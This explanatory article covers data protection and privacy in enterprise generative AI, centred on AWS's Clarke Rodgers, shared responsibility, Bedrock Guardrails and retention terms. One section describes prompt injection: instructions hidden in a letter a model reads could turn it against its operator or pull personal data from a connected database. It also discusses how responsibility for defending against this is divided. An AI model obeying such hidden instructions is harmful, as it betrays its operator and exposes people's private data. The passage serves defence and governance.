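# Clarke Rodgers on data protection and privacy when adopting generative AI

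## Who is Clarke Rodgers, and what happens to company data in generative AI?

Clarke Rodgers is a security executive at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations. He used to be a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data, and he now advises the CISOs of AWS's customers. Since 2023 he has also advised them on generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request.

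Such software is most useful to a company when it can draw on the company's own documents. Those documents often hold trade secrets or personally identifiable information (PII), which is data that identifies a person, alone or in combination with other data. Rodgers advises companies on how to give a model the necessary data without losing control of that material.

### Career

Rodgers served in the US Marines and studied management information systems at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. According to AWS's *Clarke Rodgers*, an undated company biography, he has more than 20 years' experience in security, risk and compliance, and holds two certifications in security and one in privacy. Before AWS he was CISO of Velogica, the automated underwriting business of the life reinsurer SCOR. Life insurance underwriters handle applicants' health details to judge how risky each person is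 to insure.

In 2015 Rodgers oversaw the division's complete move to AWS. According to AWS, the division moved because of its security requirements, as it wanted a SOC 2 report to show that it protected very sensitive personal data. Some companies at the time stayed out of the cloud because their security requirements were strict.

For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls, such as who can log in and how the company encrypts data, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is compulsory, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges the design of the controls on a single date, while for a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. Rodgers's division obtained a Type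 2 report, according to AWS's *Clarke Rodgers*, a later biography on the company's security blog. Such a report gives the auditor's opinion on the systems in scope during that period. It does not guarantee against a breach, and it does not cover a chatbot that staff start using a year later.

AWS also credits the move with higher availability and lower overhead but gives no figures for either. Rodgers joined the company in 2016. By June 2023 he had advised more than 700 customers, according to *Data security as business accelerator*, a report by Rodgers, McCurdy and Parham that IBM published that month in collaboration with AWS. He was then Director of Enterprise Strategy. By September 2025 he had moved to AWS's Office of the CISO, where he works with customers' security, risk and compliance executives. In March 2026 he hosted an AWS podcast episode, *High Performing Security Teams in the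 AI Era*, as a Senior Principal of that office.

### His record on generative AI

Rodgers has written little about generative AI, all of it with co-authors. His 2023 report with Chris McCurdy and Gerald Parham of IBM is mainly about data security in general and has one page on generative AI. *Securing generative AI*, published by the IBM Institute for Business Value and announced by Ahluwalia (2024) on 6 May 2024, covers the subject more fully. Two people from AWS and three from IBM wrote it, with Rodgers listed first, and it mainly covers how security duties are divided between a company and its AI supplier. Its parts are not credited to individual authors, so it is evidence of what Rodgers was willing to sign, and weaker evidence of what he would say unprompted.

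Rodgers's older blog posts cover encryption and general security practice. In one, he told companies to "Get humans away from data and systems" and to automate whatever they could. Generative AI complicates that rule, because an employee who pastes a file into a chatbot is handling the data by hand again.

Most of the rest is podcasts and interviews. A 25-minute companion podcast to the 2024 report, AWS's *Securing Generative AI* (2024), came out on 18 June with Rodgers and two IBM guests. He has also given interviews to theCUBE, the livestream studio of the technology news company SiliconANGLE Media, at Fal.Con, the annual conference of the security company CrowdStrike. He also hosts a long-running series. In AWS's *Conversations with Security Leaders*, he explains that he started it because customers kept asking him how AWS handles its own security. His guests have included two AWS chief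 executives, Adam Selipsky and Matt Garman. On these programmes Rodgers mostly asks the questions and tends to give his own view only in a remark or two.

In AWS's *Security is in Our DNA* (2025), Rodgers told Garman that moving data into the cloud can make it easier to protect, and that a company whose data is elsewhere cannot use many of the available generative AI tools. The second claim is true of tools that only a cloud provider runs, but it is too strong for generative AI in general. As the IBM Institute for Business Value report had already noted, companies can run open-source models, which anyone may obtain and adapt, on their own premises.

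AWS sells the services that Rodgers recommends, and it sponsored his 2024 and 2025 interviews on theCUBE. According to the disclosure under SiliconANGLE's *AWS bets on risk-based cybersecurity to balance control and agility* (2025), sponsors have no editorial control. It counts in his favour that he chose AWS for sensitive data as a customer, before he worked there. Still, he is likely to be more forthcoming about how to use a cloud AI service safely than about when to do without one.

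### "Yes, but"

Rodgers has consistently given a qualified yes to adopting new technology. In SiliconANGLE's *How building a security culture at AWS aims to drive trust* (2024), he rejected the old view of the security team as "the department of no". He said today's CISOs tell the business "Yes, but", meaning they will build what it asks for if it understands the risks and accepts the measures needed to reduce them. He was talking about business requests in general and did not mention AI.

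On theCUBE (2025), Rodgers was asked how a cautious security team becomes a more creative one. He said the team starts with the company's industry and its threat model, meaning its account of who might attack it and how, and uses these to decide what everyone must do. The team gives people "a little bit of reins, controlled reins" to experiment only after that. He named AI as one of those experiments.

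Mike Britton, chief information officer of the security company Abnormal AI, gave a practical argument for this attitude when Rodgers interviewed him for AWS's *AI Agents*. An employee can sign up for a new AI tool with an email address and no credit card, so a security chief who tries to block everything will fail. Britton would rather have staff bring him the idea early. Under a ban, people who expect a refusal also stop asking, and the company no longer knows where its data goes.

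The case for a plain "no" is that disclosure is hard to undo. A company cannot recall a customer list that an employee has sent to an outside service the way it can switch off a failed cloud experiment. AWS's own account of the early chatbots supports some refusals. Selipsky, then AWS's chief executive, told Rodgers in the company's *Security-First Leadership* that some of the first assistants were released "really without a security model", and that many companies banned them for a good while as a result. He clearly thought the bans were reasonable. A "yes, but" policy works only if a company can state its conditions, and for generative AI that depends on knowing where the data goes.

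### Following one request

On theCUBE, Rodgers recalled customers asking how to redact the PII they put into a model "so it doesn't escape". Chris Betz, then AWS's CISO, told Dark Reading that conversations about generative AI often start with a customer's sensitive data. "Escape" can mean several things that call for different defences.

Suppose an employee at a life insurer pastes a letter from a rejected applicant into an AI assistant and asks why the company refused and how she should reply. The model receives a prompt, which is the text or files that a user or program sends to it, including any company documents that the software adds. Even before the software adds any, her prompt contains a name, an address and perhaps a diagnosis.

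She may have sent it to the wrong place. If the insurer never approved this assistant, its security staff do not know that the letter has left, and the insurer may have no contract that governs what happens to it next. The IBM Institute for Business Value warns that well-meaning staff share private data in this way without knowing whether the tool meets their employer's security needs. It cites Samsung, which banned employees from using ChatGPT and similar tools in May 2023 after staff misused the chatbot. A longer chat increases the exposure because many assistants keep track of the conversation by resending the earlier messages with each new one, so a letter that she pasted once may be sent a dozen times.

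Besides using the letter, an assistant that the insurer built for itself would probably find the applicant's file and the relevant page of the underwriting manual, and add passages from both to the prompt. Looking up company documents at the time of a request and adding them to the prompt is called retrieval, and it does not change the model. Engineers commonly prepare for it by cutting documents into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the employee's question in the same way, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

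The resulting searchable store is often in effect a second copy of the company's files, and the access rules on the originals do not apply to it unless someone builds them in. Without those rules, an employee's innocent question can bring up a passage from a personnel record. NetApp, a data storage company, warns that retrieval systems typically draw on vast amounts of private data and can expose sensitive information if a company manages that data badly. NetApp sells products in this area, but the risk is real because a search tool can return anything it is allowed to search.

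The assembled prompt then goes to whoever runs the model. With a public chatbot, this is usually the company that made the model. With Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers, AWS hosts the model, but another firm may have built it. Ryland (2024), in a set of AWS slides, gives Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 as examples. Encryption protects the prompt in transit and in storage, but in an ordinary service the provider's machines must decrypt it before the model can process it. At that point the insurer depends on how well the provider separates one customer's work from another's and restricts its own staff.

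Selipsky assured Rodgers that Bedrock is "no more secure and no less secure" than any other AWS service. That is useful to a company that already trusts AWS with its databases, but the insurer would still need to check the contract and settings to find out how long a given service keeps a prompt and who may read it.

Logs are easy to overlook. The insurer's software may record every prompt and answer so that engineers can trace faults, and the provider may record them to detect abuse. Security teams want such records too, and the IBM Institute for Business Value asks companies whether they can monitor the content and context of a model's inputs and outputs. Such monitoring is worthwhile, but a log of full prompts contains the applicant's diagnosis. Engineers can open that log, underwriters probably don't know it exists, and it can remain after the file that the diagnosis came from is deleted.

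Finally, the model's answer can reveal things the employee never typed. If retrieval added an underwriter's private note to the prompt, the model may quote it, and the employee may paste it into her reply to the applicant. A filter that inspects only the employee's question would miss this, so a company that relies on filters such as Bedrock's Guardrails needs them to check answers too.

### Answering a request and training a model

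None of those steps changed the model. A model's behaviour comes from its parameters, often many billions of numbers, which stay the same when it answers a request. The letter affects the answer the employee gets, but it doesn't affect the next customer's answer unless someone has stored the letter and supplies it again.

Training sets a model's parameters. The software shows the model an example, measures how far its output falls from the desired text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to narrow the gap, then repeats this over a great many examples. Training data is the data used in this way, either when a developer first builds the model or when someone later adjusts it. Models mostly learn general patterns from it, but they sometimes reproduce training text word for word, especially when the text appeared many times. The 2024 report also describes "inversion exploits", in which an attacker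 with access only to the finished model extracts information about its training data.

A company can do some training itself by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, often private, set of data. The insurer might use ten thousand old letters and their replies to teach a model its house style. It would then also have to protect the collection of letters and the fine-tuned model. Even if only its own staff can use that model, some of them may extract details from letters they have no right to open.

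The wider fear is that a provider will train a shared model on its customers' prompts, so that one company's material could appear in answers given to another. Selipsky made a similar complaint about the first chatbots, saying that the data went out over the internet and everyone shared any improvement to the model. Garman, in his own conversation with Rodgers, said companies care because data loses much of its value if it leaks out and stops being proprietary.

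A provider can keep a promise not to train on customers' data and still store every prompt for a month. During that time, a thief could steal the prompts, a court could order their disclosure, or a careless administrator could expose them. The insurer therefore has to ask about storage and training separately.

Deletion also works differently for retrieval and fine-tuning. If the insurer removes the applicant's file from its retrieval store, later searches cannot add it to a prompt, although old logs may still hold it. Removing her letter from the fine-tuning set does not change a model that has already trained on it. The dependable remedy is to discard that model and retrain from the version before fine-tuning, without the letter.

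## Who is responsible for protecting the data, the provider or the customer?

When the insurer's employee asks about that letter, up to four companies may be involved: the insurer, the firm that built the assistant, the cloud provider that runs the model and the developer that trained it. To divide the work of protecting the data, Rodgers starts with the shared responsibility model, which cloud companies adopted well before generative AI. Under this model, the provider secures the underlying service, and the customer secures what it puts there and decides who may use it.

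### The division in ordinary cloud services

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. AWS secures everything from the buildings and hardware up to the virtualisation layer, the software that lets many customers share a physical machine without access to each other's work. The customer's responsibilities depend on the service. A company that rents a virtual machine through Amazon EC2 must patch the operating system, secure any software it installs and configure the firewall. With Amazon S3, a storage service, AWS also runs the operating system, but the customer must still classify its data, choose how to encrypt it and set permissions.

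The customer decides who may open a file, however much AWS manages. If the insurer lets every employee read applicants' medical records on S3, a clerk can read them out of curiosity even when AWS's part of the system works correctly.

On theCUBE in 2025, an interviewer asked Rodgers where AWS's job stops and a partner such as CrowdStrike takes over. He said AWS handles "security of the cloud", meaning everything it does to make its platform safe for customers' most sensitive work. It also offers customers tools for protecting their own environments, such as GuardDuty, which looks for signs of attack, and Inspector, which scans for software flaws. He added that CrowdStrike has a product for endpoints (laptops and other devices), which AWS lacks.

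Rodgers was describing what AWS does and sells, so he said little about the customer's own duties. A company that turns on GuardDuty still needs someone to read the alerts and withdraw the permission an intruder used.

Garman described the customer's responsibilities when Rodgers interviewed him for AWS in March 2025. He said customers need not worry about data centres or hypervisors, the programs that run virtual machines, but do need to think about who has access to what. That includes the root account, which has full control over everything in a company's AWS account, and everyone else's permissions. They must also encrypt their data, protect their account keys and secure their own applications. Garman advised chief executives to review application security with their CISO every week, much as he does at AWS.

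In the insurer's case, AWS has to keep other Bedrock customers from seeing the letter while the model processes it. The insurer has to keep its own marketing staff from finding the letter through the assistant's search. According to AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a guide for customers, a model can't control access to the data inside it or in a prompt, so the insurer's software has to check the employee's permissions before it adds a passage to the prompt.

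### Three routes to generative AI

The customer's responsibility also depends on how it obtains its model. Rodgers and his four co-authors described three routes in their 2024 report for the IBM Institute for Business Value. A company can use a ready-made application, such as ChatGPT or the AI features in Microsoft 365. It can build its own application on a platform that supplies pre-trained models, as the insurer would on Bedrock. Or it can train a model from scratch on its own data. The table lists the main duties, based on that report and, for rented machines, on AWS's general rule.

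| What needs protection | Ready-made application | Platform with pre-trained models | Model built in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider | Customer | Customer |
| Prompts | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Model | Provider | Mostly the customer | Customer |
| Infrastructure | Provider | Shared | Customer, or shared if it rents machines |

A company that buys a ready-made application has the fewest duties, but still has some. The authors ask whether it has told staff which data they may enter. They also ask whether it knows how the supplier will use prompts and answers, and whether the supplier will claim to own them. A company can't check any of this for shadow AI, the tools that employees use without its knowledge.

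AWS's matrix separates consumer applications from business applications, which come with a commercial relationship and often extra protections. AWS explains on its security blog that paying for a consumer application doesn't change its category, because staff still use it on the same terms as the public. With either type, the customer controls only its own data, while the provider controls the application and the model, so the contract matters a great deal. The insurer can't change the software, but it can refuse to send the letter until it is satisfied with the terms.

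The 2024 report is too broad on platforms. It makes the customer responsible for the risks to training data, model development and inference (running the model to produce an answer). That is fair for a company that fine-tunes a model. It should encrypt its examples, record where they came from and guard against poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to change the model's behaviour. But an insurer that only sends prompts to Claude through Bedrock has no training data of its own, and it can't inspect or repair Anthropic's. It can only choose a developer carefully, read the documentation and test the model.

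AWS's matrix is better on this point because it separates fine-tuning a model from using an existing model unchanged. In both cases, AWS tells customers to check the legal terms of both the platform and the model developer.

Few companies train a large model from scratch. Those that do are responsible for every aspect of it, including the trustworthiness of the training data and the security of the many software libraries the model depends on. The five authors cite earlier IBM research in which only 32% of executives said they continuously monitored their software suppliers. A company that trains on rented machines would still depend on the cloud provider for the buildings and hypervisors. Building in-house keeps data away from an outside model company, but the data could be less safe if the in-house security team is weaker than the outside company's.

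Many companies would find it more realistic to run an existing open model on machines they own or rent. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers this case. On rented machines, the cloud provider looks after the hardware and networks, while the customer has to supply its own filters, monitoring and safety measures. The company avoids the cost of training but loses the protections built into a platform such as Bedrock.

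### The 2023 survey

The 2024 report also contains a survey of 200 US-based executives, including chief executives and CISOs, that the IBM Institute for Business Value ran with Oxford Economics in the third quarter of 2023. They said that only 24% of current generative AI projects had a security component. Yet 82% called secure and trustworthy AI essential to the success of their business, and nearly 70% said innovation took precedence over security. According to IBM's *Enterprises’ best bet for the future* (2024), which announced the results, 81% thought generative AI needed a fundamentally new model of security governance.

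Answers like these are decent evidence of executives' beliefs and priorities, but weaker evidence of how well their companies protected data. A chief executive may report that a pilot project had no security component without knowing that engineers applied the company's usual encryption and access rules to it. Another may count a policy document that nobody follows as a security component.

The survey also included only respondents who were at least moderately familiar with generative AI and worked for an organisation that was already piloting or introducing it. Even in a random sample of 200, the margin of error on the innovation figure would be about six percentage points either way. IBM and AWS both sell security services, and a low figure might alarm the companies that buy them.

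The IBM Institute for Business Value report found that 24% of projects include a security component. In its summary of the accompanying podcast, AWS made this sound worse by saying that 76% of projects "aren't being secured". The two statements are not equivalent, because a project without its own security component may still run in a cloud account with encryption and access controls.

The report's opening summary has a similar problem. It states that organisations meet over 90% of "gen AI security requirements" through outside products and partners. But the survey question behind that figure was about how companies were enabling generative AI for security capabilities, that is, using AI in security work, so the figure is little evidence of who protects a company's own AI projects.

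The survey is three years old and covered companies at an early stage of adoption, so it can't show how many projects lack protection today.

### Is data easier to protect in the cloud?

In an AWS interview, Rodgers told Garman that data can be easier to protect once a company has moved it to the cloud. Garman went further, saying that most customers' data is less secure on their own premises and that AWS spends billions of dollars on security that customers don't spend on their data centres. Rodgers agreed about the spending.

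The claim is plausible for the part that AWS takes over. A small insurer with two server administrators can't guard buildings or patch hypervisors as well as AWS can, and once it moves it no longer has to. Rodgers's old division at SCOR moved partly for such reasons. But neither man gave breach rates, and AWS's total spending doesn't show how safe any one customer's data is. A good test would compare incidents at similar companies that did and didn't move, and would allow for the possibility that companies with strong security teams are more likely to manage a move well.

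Moving to the cloud can make the customer's part harder. An old file server may be reachable only from inside the office, whereas a mistaken permission in the cloud can expose the same files to far more people. The move also makes it easier to connect the files to an AI assistant, which was one of Rodgers's reasons for recommending it. A company that moves its records for that purpose should review who can read them before connecting them. Rodgers said only "can," which is defensible, but Garman's statement about most customers needs evidence he didn't provide.

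Garman himself raised two complications. One was data sovereignty, meaning which country's rules apply to data and whether it may leave that country. A global insurer might have to run separate copies of its assistant in several places. According to the AWS matrix, customers who use Bedrock in several regions should check that each region offers the features they need. The insurer's preferred model might be unavailable where the letter has to stay.

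The other question was who owns the encryption keys. If the customer keeps the keys to its stored files outside the provider's control, the provider can't read those files without the customer's cooperation. But the customer then has to keep its key system running and backed up, because if it loses the keys, it loses the files. Generative AI limits the benefit, since the insurer would have to allow decryption each time the assistant used a file.

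Garman said some of these measures make a system "much more difficult to operate" but that some are worth having anyway. That seems right. An insurer might accept the added difficulty to protect applicants' medical records but not marketing brochures.

### Who owns prompt injection?

Selipsky said in his AWS interview that Bedrock is as secure as any other AWS service, and that makes sense for data centres and hypervisors. The main objection to using the old division of responsibility between provider and customer for AI is that a model can go wrong even when everything beneath it is sound.

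Prompt injection is the usual example. Instructions hidden in content that a model reads can make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. A rejected applicant could put such an instruction in a letter to the insurer, and it might work without anyone breaking into AWS or stealing a password.

Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), an opinion article from April, describes how vendors responded to reports of such flaws. Over six to eight months, researchers at the writer's company found ways to steal data through AI tools and to corrupt the tools' memory. Vendors "almost universally" replied that the flaws weren't their problem. They accepted responsibility for the model itself but treated prompt injection as "out of scope". The writer doesn't name the vendors or say how many there were, so it's unclear how common this response is.

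AWS, at least, takes a similar position in public. In *Prompt injection security*, part of its Bedrock guidance, the company accepts responsibility for the Bedrock service and makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection. AWS compares the problem to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an application, for example in the name field of a web form. With SQL injection, AWS provides a secure database, and the customer has to write an application that resists the attack.

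The comparison with SQL injection is fair about who writes the application, but it makes the customer's job look easier than it is. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives the insurer's instructions and the applicant's letter together as text, and nothing guarantees that it will follow only the insurer's instructions. The insurer can limit the damage by keeping data that the employee has no right to see out of the prompt, as AWS recommends. The model's developer is mainly responsible for making the model itself more resistant to these attacks.

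In his 2025 interviews with theCUBE and Garman, Rodgers did not say who should be responsible for this risk. However, the IBM Institute for Business Value report, which carries his name, lists prompt injection among the new threats and advises companies that build on platforms to tackle them. That is close to AWS's position.

Manral (2023) made an early attempt to divide responsibility more clearly. The proposal, *Generative AI*, appeared on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. For platforms, Manral makes the provider responsible for the model and its training data. The provider may also filter some prompts, and the customer handles the rest. Manral recognises that both sides can act against malicious prompts, but does not specify where the provider's responsibility ends and the customer's begins.

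Manral's division of responsibility for ready-made applications is harder to follow. He assigns much of the prompt filtering to the "AI Service User", which he defines as a company that uses a provider's services to build applications. An insurer that only buys an application can't tell from this whether it or its supplier should do the filtering. Manral presented the proposal as a first attempt and asked for comments.

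CoSAI tries to remove such doubts with a rule that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Its worked example is close to the insurer's situation: an attacker uses prompt injection to get past a chatbot's filters and extract PII from a connected database. CoSAI divides the accountability like this:

- The model's developer answers for how easily the model falls for the attack, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
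- The cloud or platform provider answers for keeping customers' systems apart, which limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application's developer answers for filters, input checks and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the PII.
- The company that deploys the chatbot answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach and having a plan for incidents.

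This is more useful than making the customer responsible for all prevention, because each party gets work it can do. An insurer that builds its own assistant still has plenty to do, because it both develops and deploys the application.

CoSAI doesn't always follow its own rule. When an application on a platform retrieves documents and adds them to a prompt, CoSAI lists the responsibility as "shared". The insurer's assistant works this way, so the insurer would still have to agree with its platform provider on who checks retrieved letters for hidden instructions. CoSAI also notes that AWS had not published a shared responsibility model specifically for AI by May 2026. AWS's scoping matrix addresses some of the same issues, but it classifies uses of AI and gives advice without naming one owner for each component.

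The Cloud Security Alliance has since moved from Manral's proposal to a detailed list of controls. Its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) sets out five roles: the model provider, the cloud provider, the AI platform provider, the application provider and the AI customer. Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) describes a version with 247 control objectives, including one on prompt injection, and a 320-question questionnaire for assessing a company or its suppliers.

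Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) asks all four kinds of provider to help a model distinguish the user's instructions, the system's instructions and ordinary data, such as by putting marker text around each one. Before adoption, the customer should check through audits or documents that the supplier does this. Markers can help, but a model may still follow an instruction inside text marked as data, so the customer should also ask how the supplier tested the markers.

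The Alliance's guidance is closer to AWS's position than it first appears, because a company's responsibilities depend on its role. An insurer that buys a finished assistant is an AI customer and can demand protection from its supplier. An insurer that builds one on Bedrock is also an application provider, so much of the work falls to it, as AWS says. The main difference is that the Alliance's guidance gives the model's developer and the platform their own duties.

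For this to help during an incident, the company has to assign each duty to a named person beforehand. The Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to appoint separate owners for supplier risk, regulatory compliance and the way AI fits into the business. It also recommends that contracts cover logging, incident reporting and the right to audit the supplier.

Contracts matter even more because CoSAI assigns accountability but leaves it to law and agreements between companies to settle who pays when something goes wrong. One of its examples is an airline whose chatbot contradicted the company's bereavement policy. A Canadian court held the airline responsible and made it pay the customer $812.02. That dispute was about a wrong answer, not leaked data, but an applicant whose diagnosis leaked would probably also turn first to the company she knows, the insurer. The insurer could then recover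 from its suppliers only what the law and its contracts allow.

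## What data should reach a model, and does it stay private?

The insurer decides what data it sends to a model, however its contracts divide the cost of a leak. Data classification sorts data by sensitivity and gives each class its own rules for storage, access and use. The insurer can then decide once for each class what to send, instead of leaving that to each employee.

### Sorting data before anyone sends it

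Many companies sort data into about four classes, such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. Someone who understands the data should assign the class, because an engineer may not realise that an ordinary-looking spreadsheet holds next year's prices. Software can then label the file and stop people from copying it to the wrong place. AWS's *Data protection*, an older guidance paper, lists classification among the practices a company should have in place before it designs any system.

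For generative AI, the company adds a rule about which AI services may receive each class of data. AWS advises companies on its security blog to decide which classes are acceptable for each business application, write them into the data handling policy and cover them in staff training. A specific rule such as "no medical reports in this tool" is much easier for a clerk to follow than "be careful with sensitive data".

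Rodgers has said little about data classification. It doesn't come up in his 2025 interview on theCUBE or in *Building a security-first mindset*, his AWS post with Anne Grahn about the re:Invent 2023 conference. The nearest advice with his name on it is the question in the 2024 IBM Institute for Business Value report about telling staff which data they may enter. That question covers confidential, proprietary and personal data.

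Those kinds of data overlap but need different care. The insurer has legal duties to the people whose personal data it holds. Proprietary data, such as a pricing formula, loses value once competitors have it. Confidential data may belong to someone else, such as a reinsurer that shared its figures under a non-disclosure agreement. The insurer may need permission before it passes those figures to an AI supplier.

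A prompt can mix material from several files, so labels on whole files aren't enough to decide what may go into it. A sensible rule is to give the prompt the same classification as the most sensitive material in it. Even then, details that are harmless separately can identify someone when combined. For example, an insurer may have only one customer who is a 58-year-old vet in a particular village.

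### Tools the company doesn't know about

Classification can't protect data that staff paste into shadow AI. The 2024 report compares the problem to the early days of online business software, when employees signed up for services without telling the IT department. It cites a study in which 41% of employees had acquired, modified or created technology without the IT or security team's knowledge, with a predicted rise to 75% within three years. Those figures cover all kinds of technology, so they don't show how many people paste customer files into chatbots.

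A company can search its network logs and expense claims for unapproved services, but it will miss an employee who photographs a letter with her own phone. An approved tool that does the job well is probably a better defence than a stricter search.

Even an approved supplier's terms may let it store, study and train on text that the customer owns, so answering the report's question about who owns prompts and outputs doesn't establish whether they stay private. The insurer therefore needs to check what the supplier may use the text for, as well as storage and access. These checks should cover outputs too, because a summary of a medical report is still medical information.

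### An invented example: summarising claim files

Suppose the life insurer also sells income protection, which pays people who are too ill to work. Its claims handlers want a one-page summary of each file. A real insurer would also need legal advice on health data.

The insurer starts by asking what the summary is for. A handler needs to know whether the illness meets the policy's conditions and when payments should begin. She can learn both without giving the model the claimant's name or bank account details.

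| Part of the file | Class | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Policy wording | Public | Full text |
| Names of claimant and doctors | Confidential | Consistent placeholders, such as CLAIMANT and DOCTOR 1 |
| Address, bank details, social security number | Restricted | Nothing |
| Date of birth | Confidential | Age when the illness began |
| Diagnosis, treatment and dates off work | Restricted | Full text |
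| Legal advice on the claim | Restricted | Nothing |

The insurer's own software makes these changes before it sends the prompt. The list that links placeholders to real names stays on the insurer's system, and the software restores the names when the summary comes back. The prompt still contains personal data, because the age, diagnosis and work history may identify one person.

The insurer rules out consumer chatbots for restricted data and chooses a model on Bedrock that works without storing prompts. Only the handlers assigned to a claim can request or open its summary. The insurer classifies the summary as restricted, like the medical reports it is based on, and deletes it on the same schedule.

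The insurer also has to decide what to log and how long to keep it. According to Barking Iguana, a personal site with study notes for an AWS exam, Bedrock doesn't log full prompts and answers by default. If the insurer turns this logging on, the text goes into its own AWS account, and AWS's CloudWatch log service keeps it indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. The insurer in this example logs the time, user and claim number of every request. It keeps the full text only for a small test group, and deletes it after 14 days.

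### Masking personal data with Guardrails

Rodgers recommends Guardrails, Bedrock's configurable filters, for masking data. In his interview with theCUBE (2025), he said customers can use them to "make sure that PII is redacted", which people worried about data leaks had asked for. He also argued that business leaders can decide faster when such checks are already in place.

For PII, the filters work roughly like this:

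1. The insurer chooses the types of PII to look for, such as names or phone numbers. It can add its own patterns, for example two letters followed by eight digits for a claim number.
2. It decides whether finding each type should block the whole message or only mask the item.
3. Guardrails scans the prompt before the model receives it. It either stops the request or replaces each masked item with a label such as NAME.
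4. The model writes its answer, and Guardrails scans that too before passing it on.

Pattern matching reliably finds a correctly typed claim number but misses one with a digit left out. Names are harder to detect because the software has to use context. "Parkinson" could be a claimant or a disease. If the filter misses the claimant's name, it reaches the model, and if the filter masks the disease, the handler gets a summary without a diagnosis.

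Masking can also remove information the model needs to connect facts. If every person in the file becomes NAME, the model may confuse the claimant with her doctor. If every date is removed, nobody can check a 13-week waiting period. Using consistent placeholders and giving an age instead of a birth date avoids some of that loss, so the insurer in the example prepares the file itself.

Rodgers's "make sure" is too strong for a probabilistic filter. AWS's product page *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* claims that Guardrails blocks up to 88% of harmful content and catches over 75% of hallucinated responses in some uses, but it gives no figure for PII.

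*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin et al., 2025) tested whether someone who already knew a few harmless facts about a person could learn sensitive ones from redacted text. By its measure, a competing product, Microsoft Azure's commercial PII removal tool, failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset. This isn't the share of names the tool missed, because a medical history can be recognisable even after every name is removed. A stricter method, which adds random noise to hide individuals, gave better protection but made the text much less useful.

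The insurer would have to measure Guardrails on its own files. If staff marked 5,000 identifiers in a sample and the filter caught 98% of them, 100 would still have reached the model. Staff should also count the useful facts that the filter removed by mistake, and test it on passages added by retrieval as well as text that employees type.

Guardrails runs on AWS, so AWS receives the original text before the filter masks it. Masking can therefore stop data from "escaping" only if the insurer counts AWS as inside its boundary. An insurer that doesn't want AWS to receive a name has to remove it before sending the text.

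### AWS's promises about Bedrock

The terms below come from AWS, not Rodgers. AWS states on its product page that it never shares prompts or answers with model developers or uses them to train base models. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that AWS keeps this data from developers by running each developer's models in a dedicated account that the developer can't enter. Anthropic can therefore supply Claude without having access to the machines that process the insurer's prompts.

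The same article states that Bedrock doesn't store prompts or answers, but there are now exceptions that depend on the model, as described in AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS stores by default | Who may examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |
| Most OpenAI models, except the open gpt-oss models | Traffic flagged by an automated filter, for up to 30 days | Automated abuse checks |
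| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated abuse checks and AWS staff |

Separately, AWS may store and review images that its software flags as apparent child sexual abuse material, and may report them to the authorities.

AWS's pages differ on how much Fable traffic its staff may read. The abuse detection page limits human review to flagged traffic, while the retention page, which also covers the newer Fable 5.2, allows review of any request. The insurer should plan for review of any request. It should also expect storage to last 30 days, because Anthropic calls that the minimum for these models on every platform and AWS calls it the maximum.

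Anthropic justifies the rule by citing the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5, some of which people can use for harm. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards. Stored traffic can help a provider find misuse spread over many requests that each look innocent. This purpose is reasonable, but the rule also increases exposure for users it doesn't target, such as an insurer summarising medical files.

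Until 31 December 2026, AWS stores no Fable model traffic from large customers eligible for a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, according to the abuse detection page. After then, AWS will store their traffic too, although it plans to let them use their own encryption keys and storage.

The current terms are milder than the original ones. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS required customers to opt in to sharing their data with the model's developer before using it. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that the whole reason to choose Bedrock had been the deal that prompts stayed inside AWS, and wrote that AWS "broke that deal". InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic had AWS withdraw the model on 12 June, citing a US export control directive. Customers who had opted in during the three days the model was available still had data sharing enabled afterwards.

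Fable 5 has since returned, and AWS now does the reviewing itself. AWS calls the sharing option "legacy" and says it doesn't share content with developers "today". These changes address the main part of Securosis's complaint. The word "never" on the product page still deserves some caution, because for a few days AWS offered one of the strongest models only to customers who agreed to sharing.

### Settings that the customer controls

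A customer can refuse storage by setting Bedrock's retention mode to "none". Bedrock then rejects any request to a model that requires storage. The "default" mode allows whatever storage the model normally involves, and "aws_review" also allows human review by AWS. AWS doesn't necessarily store everything under these permissive modes. For example, it doesn't store Opus 4.8 traffic even in an account set to "aws_review".

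The setting applies separately in each AWS Region, a geographical area where AWS has data centres. If the insurer chooses "none" in Virginia and a developer later starts a project in Ireland, each model in Ireland follows its own default. The insurer can also give a project a different setting from the rest of the account, so that a team working with public documents can use Fable while the claims team can't.

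AWS provides a sample rule that stops anyone in an organisation from choosing a mode other than "none", and says this ensures that no prompts are ever stored. It seems to work only if the company has already set "none" in every Region it uses, because the rule blocks changes but doesn't alter existing settings.

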